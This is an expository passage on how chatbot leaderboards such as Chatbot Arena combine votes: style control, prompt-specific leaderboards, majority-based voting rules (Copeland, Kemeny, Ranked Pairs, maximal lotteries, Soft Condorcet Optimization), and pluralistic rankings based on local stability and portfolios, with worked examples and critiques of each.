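Another adjustment changes which qualities of an answer count. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which estimates how much voters favour long or heavily formatted answers and keeps that effect out of the scores. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + Σₖ γₖzₖ

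Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters give it on average. The original version used the length of the answers and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length,

z = (length of i's answer − length of j's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra words matter much more when the other answer has 20 words than when it has 500. (The actual calculation counts tokens, the word fragments that language models process.)

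Suppose γ for length is 0.6 and two models have equal scores. If one model's answer is twice as long as the other's, z is one third, which adds 0.2 to the longer answer's log-odds of winning and gives it a 55% chance. An ordinary fit would raise that model's score because of the extra wins. With style control, the length term accounts for them, so the two scores stay equal.

The fit estimates the scores and the style weights together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in style from one battle to the next, so the model's results with relatively long answers can be compared with its results with relatively short ones. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect and that formatting mattered much less.

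After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the Hard Prompts board, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place with a version of ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

Style control began as an optional view and has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena, later applied the same approach to tone, adding controls for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounded. Arena planned to extend this to all its categories.

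A style-controlled score estimates how a model would do if its answers had the same length and formatting as its opponent's. Using it means deciding that voters' preference for long, neatly formatted answers shouldn't affect which model ranks first. That is reasonable if voters are mistaking length for quality, but harder to defend if the voter is a student who finds a numbered list easier to follow, because the list then helps make the answer useful.

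The method also can't fully separate style from substance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The fit may then attribute some of the improvement to length instead of including it in the model's score. They planned randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

The length adjustment uses one weight for all the votes in a ranking, so when voters disagree about length, it removes only their average preference. If programmers like short answers and students like long ones, that average may be close to zero. The adjustment would then do almost nothing, even though length strongly affects both groups' votes, and the order would still depend on how many programmers and students had voted.

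### A leaderboard for any prompt

Frick and colleagues, who include several of Arena's founders, proposed a way to let users choose the weights themselves. Their system, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, is a language model that takes a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for every chatbot. It predicts from past votes which chatbots tend to do well on prompts of that kind, so it doesn't need their answers.

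To build it, they started with existing language models of various sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score for each chatbot. They then trained each model in one pass through up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 chatbots. For each vote, the model computed scores from the prompt, and training adjusted its parameters to make the actual result more probable. This is the usual maximum-likelihood fit, except that the scores can change with the prompt.

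One version also uses the "both are bad" votes. It adds an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero, and the chance of a "both are bad" vote rises when both chatbots have low scores. These scores also indicate whether any of the chatbots is likely to give an acceptable answer, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can't show because it only measures chatbots against each other.

To get a ranking for a chosen mix, a user supplies a set of prompts, such as a company's recent requests. The system predicts each pair's win rate on every prompt and averages the results:

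pᵢⱼ(Q) = average over prompts z in Q of σ(θᵢ(z) − θⱼ(z))

Here Q is the set of prompts and θᵢ(z) is chatbot i's score on prompt z. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to these averages then gives one score per chatbot. In the coding example, the user could set the coding share at 20% or 50% and see which model leads. The method still uses Arena's voting rule, whatever weights the user chooses.

Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes kept out of training. The overall leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than giving every outcome the same probability. The best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard improved on the overall leaderboard by several times that margin. This is strong evidence that the best chatbot depends on the prompt, but it doesn't show that tasks matter more than languages, because prompts differ in both.

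Among OpenAI's models, the system predicted that o1-mini would rate well above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on arithmetic but well below it on writing a suspenseful horror story. Which of the two ranks higher overall therefore depends on how many users ask for each kind of task.

A live trial on Arena in January 2025 tested whether such differences were large enough to exploit. The researchers entered a router, a program that passed each prompt to whichever of 34 chatbots had the highest predicted score. It tended to send mathematics to o1 and creative writing to an experimental Gemini model, the strongest single chatbot available to it. The best router scored 1389 and that Gemini model 1364. A 25-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, so choosing a chatbot for each prompt gave a modest advantage over always using the top-ranked one. The lead was larger, at 51 points, when each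 system was judged by its score in its own weakest category.

The router also did better than any of its component models on LiveBench, a test with objectively correct answers, so the differences between prompts must reflect the chatbots' abilities as well as users' tastes.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard needs far less new data than a separate board. For Chinese and mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce rankings close to those fitted directly to votes in the category, which normally need thousands of votes. The prompts need no votes of their own because the system has already learned from the 1.5 million votes in its training data. But Chinese and mathematics are both common on Arena, so the result is weaker evidence for rare tasks, where the system has fewer similar votes to learn from and researchers have fewer votes to check its rankings against.

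The system also uses only the prompt, with no information about the person who wrote it. If half of users want a brief reply to a certain question and half want a detailed one, they all get the same ranking. Frick and colleagues suggest making personal leaderboards from a user's past prompts. These would reflect what the person asks about, but not which answers that person prefers.

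## Ranking rules built on majority contests

Changing the mix of prompts or voters changes the votes behind Arena's ranking, but not the rule that combines them. Other rules from social choice theory start from the winner of each head-to-head contest instead of each model's average share of wins. These rules all rank a Condorcet winner first, so with the five voters they put C first, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit put A first. When the majorities form a cycle, the rules can produce different rankings.

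The earlier cycle, with programmers, translators and novelists as voters, is a good test of these rules. Across the three groups, 75% of voters prefer B to C, 65% prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry fit ranked the models B, A, C.

Adding a near-copy of a model can also change the Borda ranking. Suppose C's maker lists a second model, C2, which every voter ranks directly below C. C wins every contest against C2, so its Borda score rises from 42.5% to 61.7%. That moves C from last place to a tie with B for first, though no voter has changed their mind about A, B or C.

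### Copeland

Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each model beats by majority. In the cycle, A, B and C win one contest each, so they tie. A 51% win counts as much as a 99% win. *Joint Consistency* (2026) contrasts this with Bradley–Terry, which uses the size of each preference.

A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so no other model can match its number of wins. But near-copies affect the result. When C2 joins the list, B and C each gain a win over it. B beats C2 because the voters who prefer B to C also prefer B to C2. B and C now share first place with two wins each, and A drops out of the tie. The rule takes very little computation because it needs only one check per pair, or 1,326 checks for 52 models.

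### Kemeny

John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, looks for the ranking that voters disagree with least. For each possible ranking, it goes through every pair of models and counts the voters who prefer the lower-placed one. These are the totals per 100 voters for the three rankings that overrule only one majority, before and after C2 joins:

| Ranking | Disagreements | With C2 directly below C |
|---|---|---|
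| A, B, C | 35 + 25 + 60 = 120 | 205 |
| B, C, A | 25 + 40 + 65 = 130 | 195 |
| C, A, B | 40 + 35 + 75 = 150 | 265 |

The ranking A, B, C wins with 120 disagreements. It overrules only the narrowest majority, the 60% who prefer C to A. Adding C2, a near-copy of C, doubles the number of disagreements that come from overruling that majority, so the best ranking becomes B, C, C2, A. A falls from first place to last and B takes first, while C rises only from third to second.

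Kemeny's rule has a statistical justification too. If a true order exists and each voter judges any given pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order. Lanctot and colleagues explain this result in their 2025 paper and credit it to the mathematician Peyton Young. The rule also works when voters have ranked only some of the options, and *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) uses it this way to combine language models' rankings of one another.

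The main drawback is computing time. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the list grows. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, timed a standard exact method at 0.44 seconds for 18 items. Each extra item slightly more than doubles the work, so at that rate 52 models would take about 700 years. A real leaderboard should be much easier to rank. If every model in a group beats every model outside it, the whole group goes on top and the search can treat the two parts separately, so only models caught in cycles need a long search.

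### Ranked Pairs

Ranked Pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, settles the clearest contests first:

1. Sort the majorities from largest to smallest.
2. Lock in each result in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with results already locked.
3. Read the ranking off the locked results.

In the example, B over C comes first with 75%, followed by A over B with 65%. C over A, with 60%, would complete a cycle, so the rule skips it. The ranking is A, B, C, the same as Kemeny's.

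Adding C2 doesn't change this. C over C2 is unanimous and locks first, then B over both C and C2, then A over B. The rule skips the two 60% majorities against A, and the ranking is A, B, C, C2. C2 adds a second narrow majority against A but doesn't widen the first, so both are still considered last. Lanctot and colleagues, who compared nine voting rules in 2023, list Ranked Pairs as consistent when near-copies are added, and Kemeny and Copeland as not. They report that the computation for Ranked Pairs grows with the cube of the number of models, which is manageable for any chatbot leaderboard.

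### Maximal lotteries

When there's a cycle, the last of these rules holds a lottery instead of choosing a single winner. It sets each model's probability so that the model drawn wins, on average, at least half the votes against any rival.

For the cycle, the probabilities are 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. Against B, for example, the lottery draws A half the time and wins 65% of votes, draws B a fifth of the time and ties with itself, and draws C otherwise and wins 25%:

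0.5 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 50%

The same calculation gives exactly 50% against A and against C. When three models form a cycle, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets the highest probability because B beats C by the largest margin. B would do well against a lottery that often picked C, and A is the model that beats B.

In formal terms, let Mᵢⱼ be i's share of the votes against j minus j's share. A maximal lottery p satisfies

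Σᵢ pᵢMᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every model j

This is the best strategy in a two-player game where each player picks a model and the payoff is the margin between them. Standard linear programming finds it quickly. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1. C2 gets probability 0 and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged, while an exact copy of C would only share C's 30%. Khalaf and colleagues prove that this protection extends to variants that do worse than the original, such as old versions that a company leaves on the list.

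Under Borda, if two groups of voters separately choose the same winner, the combined electorate chooses it too. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule with a definite winner can guarantee this and also always elect Condorcet winners. Maximal lotteries, which return probabilities instead, can do both. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a later proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy adapted versions of Arrow's main conditions.

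However, a small change in the mix of voters can shift the probabilities sharply. In Khalaf and colleagues' earlier example, English and Spanish speakers disagree only about models 1 and 3. If 51% of voters are English speakers, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and the lottery always picks it. If 49% are, the majorities form a cycle, and the lottery picks models 1 and 3 with probability 49.5% each.

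A lottery also doesn't rank the models. A company could use one to decide which chatbot answers each request, but leaderboard readers want an order. Khalaf and colleagues put every model with a positive probability in a top tier. Lanctot and colleagues produce a full order by repeatedly removing the top tier and rerunning the lottery on the remaining models. In Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of Arena's votes, the lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rule's special treatment of cycles didn't affect which model came first.

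### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues designed Soft Condorcet Optimization to approximate Kemeny's ranking without the long search. Like Bradley–Terry, it gives each model a rating θ and sorts by it. It chooses the ratings that minimise

L = Σ N(a, b) × σ((θ_b − θ_a)/τ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of models, N(a, b) is the number of votes for a over b, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant τ sets how sharply the curve rises. If a's rating is far above b's, each vote for a over b adds almost 0 to L, and each vote for b over a adds almost 1. When the ratings are far apart, L is therefore very close to the number of votes that disagree with the ranking, which is Kemeny's count.

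The plain count changes only when two models swap places, so it doesn't show which way to adjust a rating. The smoothed version changes gradually, so a computer can start with equal ratings and keep moving them in the direction that reduces L, a procedure called gradient descent. It can also do this one vote at a time, as Elo does, changing only the ratings of the two models involved.

Bradley–Terry also minimises a sum over votes, but a vote for a over b adds log(1 + e^(θ_b − θ_a)). This is how much a vote for the lower-rated model adds under each method, with τ = 1:

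| Lead of the higher-rated model | Bradley–Terry | Soft Condorcet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Under Bradley–Terry, the penalty for an upset keeps growing with the favorite's rating lead, so the fit will shrink a large lead, or even reverse a close pair elsewhere on the list, to reduce that penalty. This suits a method meant to predict win rates. Soft Condorcet Optimization counts an upset as one disagreement, however large the lead. The two votes that changed the leader in Huang and colleagues' test were both losses to models ranked below 40th, and such upsets should barely move Soft Condorcet Optimization's ratings. Those ratings don't predict win rates, though, and only their order is meaningful.

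The paper proves that a Condorcet winner gets the highest rating allowed. The proof starts by combining the two terms for each pair, using the fact that σ(x) = 1 − σ(−x). Apart from a constant, L is then a sum of terms, one per pair, of the form

(N(a, b) − N(b, a)) × σ((θ_b − θ_a)/τ)

If c is a Condorcet winner, its margin over every rival b is positive. Raising θ_c reduces σ((θ_b − θ_c)/τ) for every b and does not affect other pairs, so it always reduces L. At the minimum, c's rating must therefore be at the upper limit. Without a limit, it would rise indefinitely, whether c won its contests with 51% of the votes or 99%.

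The theorem allows another model to reach the limit too and tie with the Condorcet winner. It also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the lowest point of L, because L can have several low points and the descent may stop at a higher one. An alternative formula has a single low point, which gradient descent will reach, but for the five voters it ranks A first, as Bradley–Terry does.

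### How well the approximation works

Lanctot and colleagues first tested the method on PrefLib, a public archive of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. For the 865 datasets with at most ten options, they could compute the exact Kemeny ranking. They measured the share of pairs that the two methods ordered differently and averaged it over datasets with the same number of options. The averages ranged from 0 to 0.043. The highest was for six options, which make 15 pairs, so the two methods ordered fewer than one pair differently on average.

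Exact Kemeny was too slow for larger datasets, but the researchers could still check whether a Condorcet winner, when one existed, came first. It did in 92% to 100% of cases for lists of up to 500 options, depending on the list's length, but in only 56% of cases for longer lists. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the software will rank a Condorcet winner first.

Another test examined missing data, which matters more for a chatbot leaderboard. The researchers simulated 20 players with fixed skills and some random variation in performance, competing in groups of four. They compared each method's ranking with the true order of skill. Soft Condorcet Optimization made the fewest errors when at least 59% of the pairs had never met, whether the groups were random or made up of players with similar skills. With random groups, this was true from 38% upward. Soft Condorcet Optimization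 outperformed Elo, which here meant a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results, mainly when similar players met. The two were about equal with random groups.

This is encouraging for sparse data, but the simulated players had a single true order. The test didn't include groups who want different things, such as programmers and novelists, so it can't show which method handles disagreement better.

The largest test used 31,049 online games of *Diplomacy*, a seven-player board game, with 52,958 players in total. Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries were too slow to rank that many players. The researchers fitted rankings to most of the games and tested them on the rest. Of the 21 pairs of players in a game, Soft Condorcet Optimization put 8.10 in the wrong order on average, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland. Even this small advantage may be slightly overstated, because 8.10 was the lowest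 error the researchers measured on the test games during fitting, and the error rose again with further fitting.

### Too few votes per pair

A majority rule relies much more than a Bradley–Terry fit on the direct votes between models A and B, because the fit can also use their results against other models. On Arena, there may be few of these direct votes. The site chooses which models to pair and, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes, it changed its sampling weights as models came and went.

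In the 2025 release, an average pair has about 67 decisive votes. If 55% of all voters prefer A to B, a sample of that size shows a majority for B about one time in five. A Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes would put the two models in the wrong order far less than one time in a thousand, if one score per model described the voters accurately. Distinguishing a 52% majority from an even split takes about 2,400 decisive votes on that pair, or more than 3 million for all pairs of 52 models. Arena has collected many more votes than that, but they are spread over several years and a much longer list of models, some of which were never on the site at the same time.

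The rules also need a policy for pairs of models that were never compared. Khalaf and colleagues set the margin to zero, as if the pair had tied. A new model that has faced only weak opponents and beaten them all then has no defeats, so a maximal lottery could place it at the top beside the real leader, or even give it all the probability.

Pairs with few votes create a similar problem for Ranked Pairs. If it sorts majorities by percentage, a 3–1 result locks before a 700–300 result. Sorting by the difference in votes avoids that but favors the pairs the site has matched most often, so the schedule affects the ranking again.

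A rule that ignores the size of majorities can miss the order that best fits the votes. Liu and colleagues give an example with four items in which one order agrees with five of the six majorities. The one majority it overrules is by far the largest, and an order that agrees with only four majorities fits the votes much better. In random examples that could contain cycles but didn't always, the order that agreed with the most majorities differed from the best-fitting order in 15% of cases with four items and 64% with 32. This criticism applies mainly to Copeland, because Kemeny, Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries all use margins.

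### Comparisons of the rules

On the 2023 Arena release, majority rules gave almost the same ranking as Elo. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also finds that GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner among the models it selected from that release, even though the votes violated stricter consistency conditions on win rates. A majority rule can thus identify a clear leader in data that Bradley–Terry describes imperfectly, although Elo could also identify the leader in this case.

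Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, compared 72 ranking methods, including many voting rules, on 20 language models. Each model answered each question from four mathematics competitions 80 times, so no contests were missing. On each competition, between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy. The methods that differed most included variants of minimax, which ranks a model by its worst defeat, and of Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes models with low Borda scores. Both rules always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. At worst, a method put roughly one pair of models in six in a different order from average accuracy. Because mathematics questions have right answers and average accuracy was the standard of comparison, the study gives little evidence about voters with different tastes.

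Liu and colleagues tested harder cases by grouping 63 language models into sets of seven with similar ability. Ten other models judged their answers, five questions at a time. Of the 3,600 resulting sets of votes, 35% contained a cycle. The researchers scored each rule by how far its ranking fell short of the best possible one on a version of Kemeny's measure that gives more weight to one-sided contests. On the votes with cycles, Copeland fell short by 7.1% of the total weight, Bradley–Terry by 8.8% and Borda by 9.9%. Schulze's rule, another majority method that resists near-copies, fell short by 9.7%.

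So not all the majority rules beat Bradley–Terry, even on a measure related to Kemeny's. With only five questions per set, many of the cycles were probably due to chance. Liu and colleagues' method, which simplifies the table of results before ranking, did best on these cases at 5.5%, but it needs votes on every pair.

Outside language models, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, measured how quickly different rules find the right order as results come in. Each round compared two of eight programs on one task. The errors below combine missing a program that belongs in the top three with putting the top three in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds:

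| Rule | Simulated tasks that mostly agree | Simulated tasks that disagree more | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Copeland | 0.018 | 0.072 | 0.037 |
| Ranked Pairs | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.043 |

Bradley–Terry did best on both sets of simulated tasks, despite its known flaws. Soft Condorcet Optimization did best on the Atari games, but the researchers had no true order for those, so they compared results with the ranking that had the fewest disagreements across the games, which is what Soft Condorcet Optimization tries to find. The maximal lotteries method also chose which programs to compare, so its errors partly reflect that choice.

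If Arena's users broadly agree, these results give little reason to expect a majority rule to rank models more accurately. The reason to use such a rule is its guarantees about Condorcet winners and, for Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries, about near-copies. Those guarantees apply to the majorities in the collected votes, so they are weakest for closely matched models with few votes between them.

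### Who makes up the majority

More votes would make each majority more certain, but they wouldn't show which users belong to it. If A beats both B and D with 60% of the votes, the 40% who voted for B may be the same people who voted for D, or mostly different people. When users broadly agree, everyone is outvoted now and then, but in a divided population the same group can lose almost every time. Both populations can produce identical results for every pair of models, and a rule that uses only those results must then rank the models the same way for both.

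Bradley–Terry has this limitation too, but it averages votes, so a minority can still change the order. Under majority rules, once slightly more than half the voters share one ranking, the model they prefer wins every contest. Copeland, Kemeny and Ranked Pairs then all return that ranking in full, whatever the other voters prefer.

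## Leaderboards that give sizeable groups a place

When slightly more than half of users share one ranking, a rule based on majority contests can put everyone else's favourite last. A leaderboard could instead keep places near the top for models that large minorities prefer. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build one using the theory of committee elections, where voters fill several seats at once and the winners should represent different groups.

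### Two populations with the same results

Their opening example has six models, a to f, and two populations of users. In the divided population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. The mixed population consists of ten groups of equal size, with these rankings:

| Groups 1 to 5 | Groups 6 to 10 |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, f, d, e | a, d, e, f, c, b |
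| c, b, d, f, e, a | a, d, e, f, b, c |
| c, d, a, f, b, e | b, c, e, f, a, d |
| a, e, b, f, d, c | b, c, e, f, d, a |
| b, e, d, f, a, c | a, c, d, f, e, b |

For every pair of models, 60% of users in each population prefer the one that comes first in the alphabet. Bradley–Terry, Copeland, Kemeny and Ranked Pairs use only these pairwise results, so they all rank the models from a to f in both cases.

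Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the mixed population, a is the favourite of 50% of users, b of 30% and c of 20%, so everyone finds their favourite. In the divided population, 40% of users find only the three models they like least.

The site can link each user's votes to find out whether the same 40% of users choose f every time. Collecting more isolated votes wouldn't reveal this. Two linked votes per user are enough here. If the site asks every user to compare f with a and then f with b, 40% of the divided population choose f both times, and nobody in the mixed population does.

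A cautious rule could rank f third in both cases. But in the mixed population, f would then replace c, the favorite of 20% of users, even though nobody there has f in their top three.

### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard called local stability. A set W of k models is locally stable if, for every model x outside W,

share of users who prefer x to every model in W ≤ 1/k

The k places have to serve everyone, so a group of more than 1/k of the users is large enough to claim one. With three places, the threshold is one third. The set {a, b, c} fails in the divided population because 40% of users prefer f to all three. The set {a, b, f} passes because everyone's favourite is in it.

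The stability ratio measures how far a set is from the limit. It is k times the largest share of users who prefer the same outside model to every model in the set. A set is stable if its ratio is 1 or less. The ratio for {a, b, c} is 3 × 40% = 1.2, so that set is not stable.

A ranking is locally stable if its top k models form a stable set for every k. In the divided population, the order a to f meets this condition for the top one and the top two, where the limits are 100% and 50%. It fails for the top three, four and five, with ratios of 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Moving f to third place fixes all three failures.

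This is a modest requirement. It puts no condition on first place, since no group can exceed 100% of users. The ranking f, a, b, c, d, e therefore passes too. The requirement also doesn't protect a minority that can't agree on a model. If 40% of users split evenly among five favourites, each favourite has 8% support, too little to guarantee it a place in the top ten. Nor is a larger group guaranteed more places. If 60% of users have the same favourite, that one model satisfies the requirement for all of them, and the other nine places in a top ten could go to models they dislike.

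Stronger standards would give a group places in proportion to its size, but they are harder to check. Haghtalab and colleagues consider one under which more than 1/(k + 1) of users can claim a place for their shared favourite, and larger groups can claim more. They prove that no method can reliably determine whether a set of k models meets this standard, even if it can collect users' rankings of any k models. The proof uses k + 1 models and k + 1 populations of users. The populations all give the same rankings of any k models, but in each population a different model has enough first-choice support to claim a place. Any set of k models leaves one out, and the rankings can't show whether that model had a claim.

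### When no stable set exists

Majority cycles can make local stability impossible. Suppose half of all users rank models 1 to 4 ahead of the rest, split equally among the orders 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3. The other half rank models 5 to 8 first, in the same pattern. Any set of three models includes at most one model from one of these two groups. If it includes only model 1 from the first group, three quarters of the users who favor that group prefer model 4 to all three in the set. That is 37.5% of all users, more than the third that local stability allows, and the same happens whichever model is chosen.

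This extends an example from *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), in which each cycle has three models and the dissatisfied group is exactly one third of the voters. That violates the paper's slightly stricter definition but not the one Haghtalab and colleagues use. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (Jiang, Munagala and Wang, 2019) shows that in some populations every possible set has a ratio close to 2, so no method can guarantee a ratio much below 2 for all populations.

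A lottery avoids this problem. A stable lottery draws a set of k models at random so that, for every model x, the share of users who prefer x to the whole set is below 1/k on average across draws. Cheng and colleagues prove that a stable lottery always exists when voters rank the options and care only about their favourite in the set.

The argument treats the choice as a game in which one player picks a set and an opponent picks a challenger. A standard theorem about such games guarantees a stable lottery if the first player can always find a good reply to a known lottery over challengers. One good reply is to draw k models independently from the opponent's lottery. The challenger is then one of k + 1 independent draws from the same lottery, so a given user prefers it to all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1). With one place, this bound is one half, as in a maximal lottery.

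### How the algorithm picks a set

A leaderboard needs a fixed set of models, so Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a method that Jiang and colleagues designed to turn stable lotteries into one. To fill k places, it works in rounds:

1. Find a stable lottery over sets of about k/2 models.
2. Choose the set from that lottery that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if the best model in the chosen set is, for them, at least as good as the best model in a quarter or more of the lottery's draws.
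3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat the process for the rest, with half as many places.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of its users unsatisfied. A set drawn from the lottery has at most a one in four chance of falling in any given user's worst quarter of draws. Averaging over users shows that at least one set in the lottery leaves no more than a quarter of them unsatisfied. Each round has half as many places as the previous one but only a quarter as many users, so the users who are hardest to please get more places per person.

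The same reasoning limits how many satisfied users can still prefer an outside model x to the chosen set. Any such user also prefers x to at least a quarter of the sets drawn from the lottery. For a lottery over sets of size s, the share of users who prefer x to the drawn set, averaged over draws, is less than 1/s, so at most 4/s of users can prefer x to a quarter or more of the draws. In the first round s is k/2, so the limit is 8/k. The second round has half the places but a quarter of the users, so it adds at most 4/k of the original population. Later rounds add at most 2/k, 1/k and so on, for a total of at most 16/k.

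Jiang and colleagues assumed access to everyone's full ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues instead estimate whether a user is satisfied from battles between models in the chosen set and models in a few sets drawn from the lottery. The number of battles per user grows roughly in proportion to k. Errors in these estimates raise the guaranteed ratio from 16 to about 19 when the estimates are very precise, and to 39 when they are looser.

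To produce a ranking, the algorithm separately finds sets of one, two, four, eight models and so on. It lists the single model first, then adds any new models from each set in order of size. The top k models always include a complete set at least a quarter as large as k. Anyone who prefers an outside model to all of the top k also prefers it to every model in that set, so the ratio for the ranking is at most four times the ratio for a set, or about 64.

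A simpler version of the algorithm adds one model at a time, each chosen for the users who are still unsatisfied. It has no comparable guarantee.

### What the guarantees are worth

These guarantees rule out nothing for short lists. A ratio of 16 allows 16/k of users to prefer the same outside model, which is everyone when k is 16. For a ranking, the limit is 64/k, so it excludes nothing until after the 64th place. The votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed from Arena's 2025 release cover only 52 models. Haghtalab and colleagues cite later work that improves the factor for methods with access to full rankings, but as noted above, no method can guarantee a ratio much below 2.

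The proof doesn't guarantee a solution to the opening example. Suppose the algorithm must fill five places for the divided population and starts with a set of two. A lottery that always draws {a, b} is stable, because the 40% who prefer f are fewer than half. Since the lottery can only draw that set, the algorithm would count every user as satisfied and might never add f. The final ratio would be 2, which is well within the guarantee.

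The theorem shows that a stability ratio can stay below a fixed number no matter how many models and kinds of user there are. We need the experiments to judge whether the method helps with lists of ordinary length.

### Tests on simulated users

Haghtalab and colleagues had to simulate their users because their method chooses each user's next battle partly from that user's earlier answers, which isn't possible with votes Arena has already collected.

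The first experiments used artificial populations with k clusters of users and 20 models. Each cluster had its own random central ranking, and its users' rankings varied around it. The algorithm always found a stable set of k models. Bradley–Terry's top k was unstable for many values of k when users stayed fairly close to their cluster's ranking. Since the central rankings were unrelated, the clusters disagreed far more than Arena's users probably do.

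A second test used Arena's 2025 release. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking of the top 20 models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each ranking became the centre of a cluster of users, and the cluster's size depended on the category's share of the votes. A parameter φ controlled how much users' rankings varied within a cluster. Each pair of models that a user ranked in the opposite order from the central ranking multiplied the probability of that user's ranking by φ. At φ = 0.1 most users' rankings nearly matched the central one, and at φ = 0.9 they varied widely.

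| Variation within clusters | Where Bradley–Terry was unstable | Where the two new rankings were unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Low (φ = 0.1) | Top four and top five | Nowhere |
| Medium (φ = 0.5) | Top five | Nowhere |
| High (φ = 0.9) | Nowhere | Nowhere |

When variation was high, no large group shared a favourite, so stability was easy to achieve. The ratios for the new rankings never exceeded 1, which is much better than the theory guarantees. The version that adds one model at a time did slightly better than the version with a guarantee.

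The published category rankings suggest a reason for Bradley–Terry's failures. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in the two largest categories, which together had 30% of the simulated users, but Bradley–Terry put it sixth overall. At φ = 0.1, about 90% of users keep their cluster's first choice, so roughly 27% of all users would prefer the preview to every other model. That exceeds the thresholds for the top four (25%) and the top five (20%), but not the top three (33%).

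If so, these users had little to complain about, because the second-ranked models in those two categories, the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of ChatGPT-4o, held the top two places in the Bradley–Terry ranking. Most of the "excluded" users could therefore have had their second choice, while the minority in the divided population was left with its three worst. Local stability treats both cases alike because it ignores how much better the outside model is. In one example run, the version that adds one model at a time put the two Gemini models first and second, so someone who tries the top two would not obviously get more variety.

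The simulation also assumes that each user has a fixed ranking and always votes by it, but real votes are noisier. Suppose a user prefers f to all of the top five, but each vote matches that preference only 80% of the time. The user then has only a 33% chance of choosing f in all five battles, so a site that treated every vote as the user's true preference would miss most of the group.

### A small collection of rankings

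Moondra and colleagues, who argued that Arena's global ranking hides conflicts between language groups, propose publishing several rankings together. They call such a collection a portfolio. A ranking covers a vote for model a over model b if it gave a a high enough chance of winning:

P(a beats b) ≥ 1 − λ

Here λ is the allowed error. At λ = 0.35, a ranking covers only the votes whose winner it gave at least a 65% chance. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does.

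They looked for the smallest portfolio that covers a chosen share of votes, usually 95%, choosing from 389 candidates: the global ranking and the 388 group rankings described earlier. A greedy algorithm starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes. It is quick but can choose more rankings than necessary.

The other method is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the variables are yes-or-no choices. Let tⱼ be 1 if the portfolio includes ranking j, and uᵢ be 1 if vote i counts as covered. For n votes and a target share ν, the program minimises

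Σⱼ tⱼ

subject to

Σᵢ uᵢ ≥ νn, and uᵢ ≤ Σ tⱼ over the rankings j that cover vote i

The last condition stops the program from counting a vote that no chosen ranking covers. Solving the program exactly can take too long, so Moondra and colleagues solved a version that allows fractions and then rounded the result. At λ = 0.5, this method needed four rankings to reach 95% coverage, and the greedy algorithm needed five.

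In their main result, five rankings covered over 96% of votes at λ = 0.35, while the global ranking covered 21%. They conclude that most users fall into one of five preference clusters.

Coverage can't support that conclusion, because it uses the best of the five rankings for each vote, chosen after the vote is known. Suppose someone made up five rankings by tossing coins, so that they contained no information about users, and spaced the scores so widely that every prediction was confident. Each ranking would have an even chance of predicting any given vote correctly, so the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Two such rankings would cover every vote if one were the exact reverse of the other.

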